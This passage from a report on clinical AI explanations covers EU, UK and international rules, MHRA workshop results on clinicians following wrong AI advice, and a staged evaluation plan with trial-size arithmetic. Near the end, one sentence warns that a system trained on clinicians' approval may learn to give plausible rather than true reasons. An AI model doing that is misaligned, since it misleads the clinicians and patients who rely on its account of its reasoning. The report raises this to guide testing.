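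The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. This suits credit cases, since the applicant can check the data and perhaps change them. It needs more care on a hospital ward, where a relative may mistake the explanation for advice about treatment.

It is unclear how far the ruling applies to hospitals. The right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have serious effects, so it would seem not to apply when a doctor makes the final decision. But in 2023 the same court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If hospital staff nearly always follow a risk score, a patient could argue that the software made the decision. Evidence that staff rely too much on the score, which vendors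 usually treat as a design issue, might then determine whether the patient has a right to an explanation.

### United Kingdom

According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 do not address explainability, transparency or interpretability, and current guidance is vague about all three. The MHRA regulates medicines and devices in the UK, and the AI Airlock is its programme for testing real products with their makers before it writes new rules. The pilot ran from May 2024 to March 2025, and four products completed it.

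OncoFlow suggests cancer treatments for a clinical team to consider. The MHRA used it to compare written statements about how the software works, step-by-step reasoning, and SHAP charts. At the workshops described in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not official policy, people from the regulator, the health service and industry agreed that developers, regulators, clinicians and patients need different explanations. They worried that too much information may reduce confidence and that missing detail may lead to blind trust. They favoured short summaries that let a reader open further detail, and some wanted an official template for written statements.

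The workshop participants also discussed BS/AAMI 34971, a technical standard that applies risk management to machine learning. Under the standard, a manufacturer that can't fully explain an opaque system must justify this and reduce the risk in other ways. The 2024 principles on transparency don't require an explanation either, but they also don't require manufacturers to justify leaving one out.

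FAMOS, another product in the pilot, monitors AI performance after hospitals start using it. In tests with 180 reports at two hospitals, it helped reveal a pattern of over-reliance at one of them. Fatigue, time pressure, distraction and inexperience contributed. The MHRA notes that the existing usability standard does not fully address "explainability-driven over-reliance", the danger that an explanation itself makes staff too trusting. Regulators rarely name this risk. The report recommends high-level expectations for explainability, with examples for different groups of readers, and guidance on who should monitor how staff use AI.

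The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA set up in September 2025, published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Most concern oversight of a product over its lifetime rather than its explanations. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the press release, describes a proposal for staged authorisation, in which new models would start under close supervision and be allowed wider use if they perform safely. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring, a searchable public record of safety problems, stronger enforcement powers and a proportionate way of telling patients when AI plays a part in their care.

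The clearest recommendations on explanations concern how people use a device. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB, which investigates patient safety problems in England, welcomes a proposal that the MHRA guide manufacturers on human factors during development, design and testing. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* also lists user-centred design and transparency for device users. The UK would have something close to a requirement for evidence of understanding if the MHRA's guidance included tests of comprehension and reliance, but not if it covered only screen layout and readable labels.

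The Commission could draw on workshops with 78 members of the public, who gave accuracy top priority and considered human oversight a critical condition. The press release also mentions proportionate rules and equal care for different groups, but no principle about explanations. This fits the British citizens' juries of 2021, whose members preferred accuracy to explanations in medicine. People who answered the Commission's call for evidence raised explainability, as HTN (2026) reports, but they were volunteers, and many probably had a professional interest.

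The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. This commits the government to act, but the 2002 regulations remain the law until new legislation or guidance appears. The Commission found that the makers of many AI products declare them to be in the lowest risk class, which lets them sell the products without an independent check. For those products, even a good rule about explanations would depend on manufacturers' own claims that they comply.

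### International guidance

The World Health Organization has no power to regulate devices, but national authorities often borrow from it. Its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health includes transparency, explainability and intelligibility among six principles. It calls for outputs to be explained "to the extent possible" and in a way that suits the capacity of the person receiving the explanation, but gives no method for checking whether that person understood.

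In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, in which the American, European, British and other authorities coordinate their rules, published ten principles of good machine learning practice. They build on a 2021 list from the American, Canadian and British regulators. One principle is to give users clear, essential information. Another is to focus on how the human and the AI perform as a team, not on the model alone. Following the second principle would require measuring most of what the experiments with clinicians measure, including how often people follow the AI when it is wrong, but the principle is not legally binding on manufacturers.

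### How regulators reacted to real explanations

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops that the MHRA convened with regulators, clinicians and data scientists. The data scientists had trained three models on the records of 10,000 synthetic patients to predict who was at high risk of a heart attack. They showed the group each model's accuracy, rankings of its most influential inputs, and explanations of individual predictions.

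The regulators found the rankings of inputs valuable, and these rankings differed between models. A history of angina or a heart attack ranked first for the logistic regression and the neural network, while age ranked first for the random forest. The region where a patient lived was among the top five inputs only for the logistic regression. The regulators concluded that a manufacturer should compare several models before choosing one, and that clinicians should check whether the influential inputs make medical sense.

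The regulators showed little interest in why the software had reached a decision about an individual patient. Their main concern was whether clinicians could use such explanations safely. This division of labour is reasonable, since a regulator approves a product and never meets the patient. Its drawback is that an overall ranking of inputs can hide the one that matters most for the few patients in greatest danger.

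One example gave the regulators good reason to worry about safety. The neural network was 97% confident about two patients but wrong about one, whom it had placed at high risk. LIME showed that the network had relied on the patient's age, weight, irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and stroke. These factors are all medically sensible, so the explanation did not reveal the error. Clinicians also found the LIME charts slow to read, though the data scientists had thought they were simple.

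The regulators thought a simpler model might be more suitable if it performed about as well as a complex one. In these workshops, choosing the simpler model would have removed the need for LIME, because the readable logistic regression outperformed the neural network being explained. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), the logistic regression scored 0.90 and the neural network 0.80, the lowest of the three models. The random forest scored highest, at 0.96.

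The team then ran a pilot in which eight other clinicians each assessed ten of the synthetic patients, first alone and then with the network's prediction, its confidence and an explanation. They chose the cases so that the network was right about eight of the ten. A majority of the clinicians initially disagreed with the network on six patients. After seeing its output, the majority switched to its answer on five of those six.

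Overall accuracy improved, mostly because clinicians had rated too many low-risk patients as high-risk. But the majority had correctly identified one high-risk patient and then switched to the network's wrong answer. If the other four changes were the low-risk patients whom the network had classified correctly, the majority went from six right answers to nine. By the two reliance rates, the clinicians switched in all four cases where they should have, but kept their answer in only one of the two where they should have.

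The regulators read the mistaken change as a sign of automation bias, and that reaction matters more than the gain in accuracy. A pilot with eight people and ten invented cases can't show how common the problem is. It also can't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the clinicians saw it together with the prediction and the confidence score. Alattal and colleagues credit explanations with raising trust and accuracy, but the prediction alone might have produced the same changes. All the clinicians reported more confidence in their diagnoses, presumably including those who had switched to a wrong diagnosis for the missed patient.

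### Should rules require explanations?

Most current rules require information about the device and leave explanations of its outputs to the manufacturer. Regulators could instead require an explanation with every clinical AI system, or keep explanations optional and require evidence about any that a vendor offers.

Supporters of a mandate can cite Amann and colleagues, who see explanations as part of what medicine owes patients. Vendors have little commercial reason to supply them unless a rule requires it. Participants in the MHRA's workshop on OncoFlow added that regulators can't predict how a system will fail without some insight into how it works. That is a good argument for giving regulators access to the model, but a weaker one for showing explanations to clinicians on the ward, since regulators could study the model before approval without any clinician seeing the results.

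Babic, Gerke and colleagues, who warned of "ersatz understanding", argued in *Science* in 2021 against making explainability a strict requirement for medical AI. They thought regulators should focus on what bears directly on safety and effectiveness, such as well-designed clinical trials. Experiments with clinicians since then mostly support them, because explanations produced small gains. A mandate would also be easy to meet badly, since any developer can add SHAP or a heatmap to a finished model in an afternoon, whether or not the explanation is accurate or useful to the reader.

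A rule about evidence would catch these cases. A vendor that displays an explanation would have to show that it describes the model, that the intended readers understand it, and that it does not make them follow wrong advice more often. The third part is expensive. Suppose that clinicians who see only the output keep a correct answer 80% of the time when the AI is wrong, and the vendor wants to show that its explanation lowers this rate by no more than ten percentage points. With the usual error rates, and no true difference between the groups, each group needs

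7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.10² ≈ 251 decisions

in which the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong. In the earlier example, only ten cases in 100 were of this kind, so a trial with ordinary cases would need about 2,500 per group. The vendor can get by with far fewer if it deliberately selects cases that the AI gets wrong. But clinicians may notice that the software fails unusually often and become more careful than they would be on a ward. The number also rises if each clinician contributes many decisions, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

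A large manufacturer could afford such a trial, but a start-up might not. The cheapest way to comply would be to remove the explanation. Vendors would probably do this most often where they expected poor results, which is partly the point of the rule, but they might also remove useful displays that they couldn't afford to test. In the United States, the decision support test creates the opposite incentive, because a vendor that removes the reasons may lose its exemption from device regulation. An evidence rule that covered only regulated devices would therefore miss the products whose legal status depends on their explanations.

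The evidence rule does not help a patient who wants reasons as a matter of fairness, such as one refused the last intensive-care bed. For decisions like that, a duty to explain makes sense even if explanations never improve a diagnosis, and European law roughly follows this approach. Article 86 and the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling give rights to people who object to a decision about themselves, and neither requires a chart on a clinician's screen. For tools that advise a clinician, present evidence favors requiring device information and testing any explanation that comes with the advice. If good trials show that some kind of explanation reliably helps doctors catch the software's mistakes, regulators could require it as they do other safety features.

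Written rationales would make the second rule hard to enforce. A SHAP chart appears only if a developer builds it, but a language model will give reasons whenever a doctor types "why?", so a vendor could claim to offer no explanations even though its product gives them. The rule would have to require testing of any reasons that users can get from the product in ordinary use, or else require the vendor to block such questions.

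## A staged evaluation from design to routine use

Developers and hospitals can collect evidence about an explanation in stages, as drug companies do for a medicine. The cheap tests, on stored data or in a simulation, come first so that a bad explanation fails before it reaches patients. At each stage, the team writes down a pass mark before it sees any results and decides what it will redo after a failure. Published proposals each cover part of this process, and the sequence below combines them.

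| Stage | Who takes part | What they measure | What counts as passing | Where a failure sends the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree the purpose | Developers, nurses, doctors, patients, the hospital's safety officer | Whether the requirement names a reader, a situation and a decision | All of them accept one written requirement that results could prove unmet | Back to the ward to watch the work, or on without an explanation |
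| 2. Test on stored data | Developers, with clinicians as raters | Stability, fidelity, plausibility, calibration | Scores within limits for nearly all patients, not just on average | To the explanation method, or to the model if it has a fault |
| 3. Simulate use | Nurses who would use the display | Comprehension, and reliance when the AI is right and wrong | Most nurses understand it, and they don't start accepting many more errors | To the display, or to the purpose if nurses understand it but don't need it |
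| 4. Run silently beside care | Hospital IT staff and reviewers | Missing data, calibration, changes from hour to hour | Results on live data match those on stored data | To stage 2 |
| 5. Use live on a small scale | One or two wards and a safety lead | How often nurses see the explanation, overrule the AI or make errors | Nurses use it as planned, with no serious harm from the display | To stage 3, after switching the display off if it is unsafe |
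| 6. Run a comparative trial | Many wards and independent evaluators | Correct decisions and patients' outcomes | The explanation beats the AI's output alone | To stage 3 with a new display, or to the output alone |
| 7. Monitor and re-test | Vendor and hospital | Accuracy, reliance and changes in the explanations | All stay within the limits set at release | To the earliest stage that the change affects |

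### Agreeing the purpose

The ward's team already has its explanation requirement for nurses, who must decide whether to repeat a reading or call a doctor. The team then adds a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "nurses notice doubtful readings more often with the explanation than with the risk score alone". "Nurses find the model transparent" is too vague to be shown false. If nobody can name a decision that the explanation should improve or a right that it should serve, the team can leave it out and avoid having to test it.

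Purpose is also the first item in the *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025), a 14-item checklist for studies of explanations in clinical software. According to the paper, the purpose can help a team choose the explanation method. Counterfactuals, for example, suit "what if" questions but may overload staff in intensive care. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) models its phases for clinical AI on drug trials and recommends that researchers observe the workflow before anyone builds a prototype.

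### Testing on stored data

The team next runs the bench tests of stability, fidelity and plausibility. On the ward, changing only the lactate value hardly affects the output, which shows that the model responds to whether a doctor ordered the test. The team therefore retrains the model without that signal and repeats the whole stage.

In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) add two checks that tests of explanations usually leave out. The first is calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match what happens to patients, and the second is a rule for what the software does when data are missing. Clinicians tend to treat a figure for certainty as a kind of explanation, so a badly calibrated "60 in 100" misleads them as much as a false list of reasons. Bakumenko and colleagues say that a team at this stage can claim that an explanation describes the model, but not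 that it is usable or useful, because no user has tried it. Their principles come from existing literature, and nobody has yet followed real projects to see whether the principles help.

CLIX-M is most useful here for its rating scales. Several clinicians rate how relevant an explanation is, how well it fits medical knowledge and whether they could act on it, each from 1 to 4, and the team reports the three ratings separately. Brankovic and colleagues also recommend comparing the main inputs behind correct and incorrect predictions, which can suggest what causes common errors.

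CLIX-M's advice to show users only highly relevant and actionable inputs is risky. It would leave out or play down an input like length of stay, which predicts deterioration but gives staff nothing to do. If length of stay contributed 0.25 to a patient's risk and the display omitted it, a nurse might look for the cause among the blood results. A line that reads "other factors: 0.25" would avoid this. CLIX-M also has no item that requires comparing decisions with and without the explanation, so a team could complete it without learning whether the explanation helps. CLIX-M is provisional, and its developers still plan a wider expert consensus process and field testing.

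In *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems for Health*, Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues (2025) propose XAIHealth and try it on a model that looks for COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays, with heatmaps as explanations. XAIHealth puts technical tests before tests with users, and the team returns to the starting phase after a failure in either. They scored the heatmaps' stability from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) and accepted anything up to about 0.1. The heatmaps passed with an average of 0.082, but the standard deviation was 0.108, so some images must have been well over the limit. A better pass mark would specify what share of patients may exceed the limit.

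They did not test fidelity, because no available measure had proved fully reliable. Skipping this test undermines their reason for the fixed order, which is that users' trust is irrelevant if the explanation is false. An imperfect check, such as scrambling the model's weights to see whether the explanations change, would still have caught the worst methods.

### Simulating use

XAIHealth's second phase measured specialists' trust in the pneumonia model. Two users averaged 0.095 on a score that combines trust with the model's accuracy, where 1 means complete trust. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues judged the system unfit for use and sent it back to the start. The team did well to apply its own rule, but trust is the wrong criterion. The model was right about 80% of the time, and a specialist who trusted it completely would have accepted all its mistakes.

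A team can screen displays before it recruits any nurses. *EASL* (Prince, Hankinson and Görg, 2023) describes a method in which researchers train a program to do the reader's task with only the information on the display. If the program can't learn the task, people probably can't do it either. In the ward example, a program given only the attributions of 0.30 and 0.20 can't work out the risk with a normal blood pressure, because models that would give different answers can produce the same attributions. The EASL software lets a team store scans, build a display and record what users do with it. Prince and colleagues have used it for a pilot study of AI-assisted diagnosis.

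Suppose the ward's team still tries the list of attributions with 40 nurses, and 24 of them misjudge the risk after the slipped cuff because they subtract blood pressure's share. The team replaces the list with the readings, how old each reading is, and the risk with a normal blood pressure, which is 0.30. Nurses now get the question about the cuff right. The team also asks whether a drug that raises blood pressure would halve the danger, and 36 of the 40 correctly answer that they can't tell from the display.

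The nurses then judge recorded cases, including some that the AI gets wrong. They also need to judge some cases without AI, which adds little work. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians made four to six treatment decisions each, with AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case. Of the unaided decisions, 47.1% (106 of 225) were optimal, which gave the researchers a baseline without a separate group of physicians.

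On the ward, the explanation raises the correct switching rate from 45% to 63% and lowers the correct resistance rate from 80% to 70%. The simulation is too small to show whether the fall in correct resistance is real. With about 50 decisions per group in which the nurse was right at first and the AI was wrong, researchers can reliably detect only a fall from 80% to 55% or lower. The team continues, but records over-reliance as an unresolved risk that the trial must test.

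### Running silently beside care

In a silent run, the software calculates risks and explanations for current patients, but nobody caring for them sees the results. Live data are messier than stored data, where someone has usually filled in the gaps. The ward's team discovers that most patients have no recent lactate result. The software substitutes an average, which the display sometimes ranks among the main reasons. The team therefore returns to stage 2 to make the display show "not measured" and to repeat the tests with missing values.

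The team can also use the silent run to check calibration. If it finds 100 patients with a predicted risk near 0.60, it can estimate their true rate to within about ten percentage points. To estimate it to within five, the team needs about 370 patients.

The run also helps the team to predict whether a trial is worth the money. Reviewers who don't know what the software predicted judge 1,000 of the nurses' ordinary decisions. They can't rely on outcomes alone, because a nurse who calls a doctor early may prevent the deterioration and make a good prediction look like a false alarm. Suppose the software was right in 800 cases, and the nurses were wrong in 176 of those. In the other 200, the nurses were right 120 times. With the changes in switching and resistance from the simulation, the explanation should produce

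0.18 × 176 − 0.10 × 120 ≈ 20

more correct decisions per 1,000. That is a gain of two percentage points, which is similar to the gains in most of the experiments with clinicians.

### Using the explanation live on a small scale

Once nurses act on the display, it can help or harm patients, so the first live use takes place on one or two wards under close supervision. Researchers can report these studies using DECIDE-AI, an international guideline from 2022 with 27 items. They should describe how much people used the system, when and why users disagreed with it, what errors occurred and whether users improved with practice. The guideline has no item on explanations, because its expert panel knew of no generally accepted way to measure them. The ward's team has to add its own measures, such as how often nurses saw the explanation and whether they then repeated a reading.

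Few researchers seem to report this much. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) scored 19 early clinical studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease. The studies met 84.7% of the general items but only 30.3% of those specific to AI, and none cited DECIDE-AI. About half were published before the guideline or in the same month, so the review is better evidence of how much was missing than of whether researchers ignore the guideline.

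Small live studies can prevent a wasted trial, though they can't show that an explanation improves decisions. If nurses have to tap an extra button to see the reasons and do so for only 30% of alerts, the expected gain shrinks from two points to 0.6. The number of decisions a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected gain, so the trial would need about 11 times as many. The team would then move the explanation onto the alert itself, try that version in the simulation and return to the ward.

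### A trial that isolates the explanation

Park and colleagues recommend comparing people who have the AI with people who don't. A trial of an explanation also needs a third group, who see the AI's output without the explanation. The results have to be reported separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. These figures are imaginary but are derived from the ward's earlier results, for software that is right 80% of the time.

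| What nurses see | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78% | 60% | 74.4% |
| Risk score only | 88% | 48% | 80.0% |
| Risk score and explanation | 92% | 42% | 82.0% |

The AI's output adds 5.6 points and the explanation adds 2. In a trial without the middle group, all 7.6 points would appear to come from the explanation. The table also shows, though, that when the AI is wrong, nurses do worst with the explanation. At a hospital where the software is right less than 60% of the time, the explanation would lower overall accuracy.

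*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes a study with these three conditions. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for patients from a set of 40 records without AI, with the AI's dose, and with the dose and its explanation. Any improvement in accuracy was slight and not statistically significant. If every clinician judged every record, there were 320 decisions per condition, enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 88% but not from 80% to 82%.

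Recent experiments show that overall figures can be misleading about how people rely on AI advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians switched to correct advice 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. When a citation supported the advice, switching rose from 34% to 77% and resistance fell from 92% to 35%. Supported and unsupported advice concerned different questions, so the citations may not explain the whole change. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI that combines several kinds of data and found that written explanations improved appropriate reliance overall. Participants overruled wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Explanations increased adherence by a similar amount whether the advice was right or wrong, so the improvement came from participants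 following the AI more often rather than from better distinguishing good advice from bad.

Researchers also have to decide what to randomise. If the same nurse sees explanations for some patients and not others, what they learn about the model from one patient may affect how they treat the next. Randomising whole wards avoids this, but the trial then has to include more decisions. Park and colleagues also describe the stepped-wedge trial, in which every ward starts without the software and wards switch to it at different times. This suits hospitals that eventually want the software in all their wards. If wards received the score first and the explanation later, every nurse would have practised with the score before seeing the explanation, which could still affect the result.

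A live trial can't include planted errors, so it contains only the mistakes the software makes by itself. The simulation is still better for studying rare and dangerous errors.

### How many decisions a trial needs

For a rise from 80% to 82%, with the conventional 5% two-sided significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs

7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.02² ≈ 6,000 independent decisions.

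The same formula gives about 460 per group for the 7.6-point difference between no AI and the full display. That may be one reason so many studies compare explained AI with no AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised simulation in which AI raised doctors' adjusted accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%. Only 260 consultations were enough to detect this 12-point gain.

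Decisions by the same nurse are correlated, because some nurses are more cautious than others. If each nurse contributes 50 decisions and 2% of the variation comes from differences between nurses, the number of decisions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, to about 12,000 per group. With three groups and ten decisions a day from each ward, the trial needs 60 wards for two months. Judging the decisions is the larger burden. At five minutes each, 36,000 decisions take 3,000 hours, nearly two years of full-time work for one reviewer.

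A much cheaper option is a simulation in which each nurse judges the same cases with and without the explanation, some weeks apart. The comparison depends only on answers that change between the two sessions. If the explanation corrects 4% of answers and spoils 2%, researchers need about 1,170 pairs of answers. If another 5% of answers change by chance in each direction, they need about 3,130. The result would apply to recorded cases, not to care on a real ward.

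### Monitoring explanations and re-testing after changes

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes five checkpoints for explanations within the safety paperwork that the NHS already requires, from the first list of hazards to monitoring after release. Its main contribution is to specify where each result is recorded, so that a bad one becomes a hazard that someone has to resolve. In a simulated example, SHAP shows that a sepsis model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The team logs this as a hazard, retrains the model and then watches for later changes in its explanations. Nobody has tried the framework in a live NHS service. It also has a weakness, because a model may rank inputs as a textbook would and still predict worse, so the team should check the retrained model's accuracy before closing the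 hazard.

Explanations can change while the model stays the same. In the ward of 100 patients described earlier, the average predicted risk is 0.12. If sicker patients arrive, so that 70 have neither sign, 20 have low blood pressure only and ten have both, the average rises to 0.17. SHAP divides the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average among the model's inputs. If the software updates its average every month, the shares for a patient with a risk of 0.60 add up to 0.43 instead of 0.48. The hospital can keep a fixed set of old records and run every new version on it to separate such changes from changes in the software. A shift on the fixed records comes from the software, while a shift only on current patients comes from the patients or from how staff record their data.

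Hospitals can also find over-reliance without reviewing every case. If nurses follow the software for 91% of patients and it is right for 80%, they must be accepting wrong output for at least 11%. If they follow it for only 78%, the hospital can't tell from these two figures alone whether they are accepting wrong output. The hospital can repeat part of the simulation in annual training to see whether nurses still reject wrong advice.

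The stages that a team has to repeat depend on the change.

| Change | Stages to repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model on newer data | 2 and 4, and 3 if its accuracy or the reasons it gives change noticeably |
| A designer alters the display | 3 and 5 |
| The hospital offers the software to a new group, such as paramedics | 1 onwards |
| The vendor replaces the language model that writes the reasons | 2, including tests with misleading hints, and 3 |

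Park and colleagues warn that a model that keeps learning may have to repeat several phases at once. Ko (2026) says hospitals should monitor calibration, drift and the number of alerts for predictive software, while generative software needs version control, traceable sources and human checks.

Under a 2026 framework for radiology, developers build the tools for collecting feedback, vendors organise the data, and hospitals lead local validation and monitoring. This division makes sense because only the hospital sees its own patients and staff, and usually only the developer can change the model. The framework also allows explanations to adapt to each user's preferences, which would make monitoring harder. A system that learns from clinicians' approval may learn to give plausible reasons instead of true ones, so the team would have to repeat the fidelity tests as the explanations change.

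### Whether anyone would do all this

One objection is that companies rarely run trials even of the device itself. Lunde (2026) examined the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and could link only 34 to registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted results, and three had evaluated outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. A trial of an explanation is harder still, because it needs an extra group and the expected effect is smaller.

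Hospitals can study AI in thousands of patients during ordinary care, although the studies below did not test explanations. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long randomised trial of a chatbot for patients that covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits at one large Chinese hospital. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review, includes American studies of decision support with 6,848 and 20,506 patients. According to Lunde, the obstacles to trials are financial incentives, the difficulty of running them at several centres and a US approval route that relies on similarity to earlier devices. Companies have little reason to pay for a trial if they can sell their product without one.

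Most teams will therefore stop before stage 6, which is reasonable for many products. A two-point gain may not justify the three thousand hours of review needed to confirm it. The effort should match the harm a wrong output could do.

| Use | What a wrong output can do | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter that a doctor edits | Waste time or put a mistake in the letter | Stages 1 to 3, then monitoring |
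| Warning nurses that a patient may deteriorate | Delay a call to a doctor or cause needless ones | Stages 1 to 5, then monitoring, with a trial shared between hospitals if possible |
| Advising that a patient go home or not get an intensive-care bed | Cost a life with little chance of correction | All seven |

Gigiu likewise suggests starting with lower-risk uses, but names triage as one of them. Emergency triage belongs in the last row, since a patient may get worse before anyone checks on them again if the software wrongly puts them at the back of the queue. The hospital's safety officer should choose the row, because a vendor gains by choosing the cheapest one.

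A team that stops early should also limit its claims. After stage 5, the ward's team could say that nurses understand the display, that it matches the model and that the simulation found no large rise in over-reliance, but not that the explanation improves decisions. If the hospital doesn't think those findings justify the risk of a small rise in over-reliance, it can switch the explanation off and keep the risk score, provided the score has passed its own tests.
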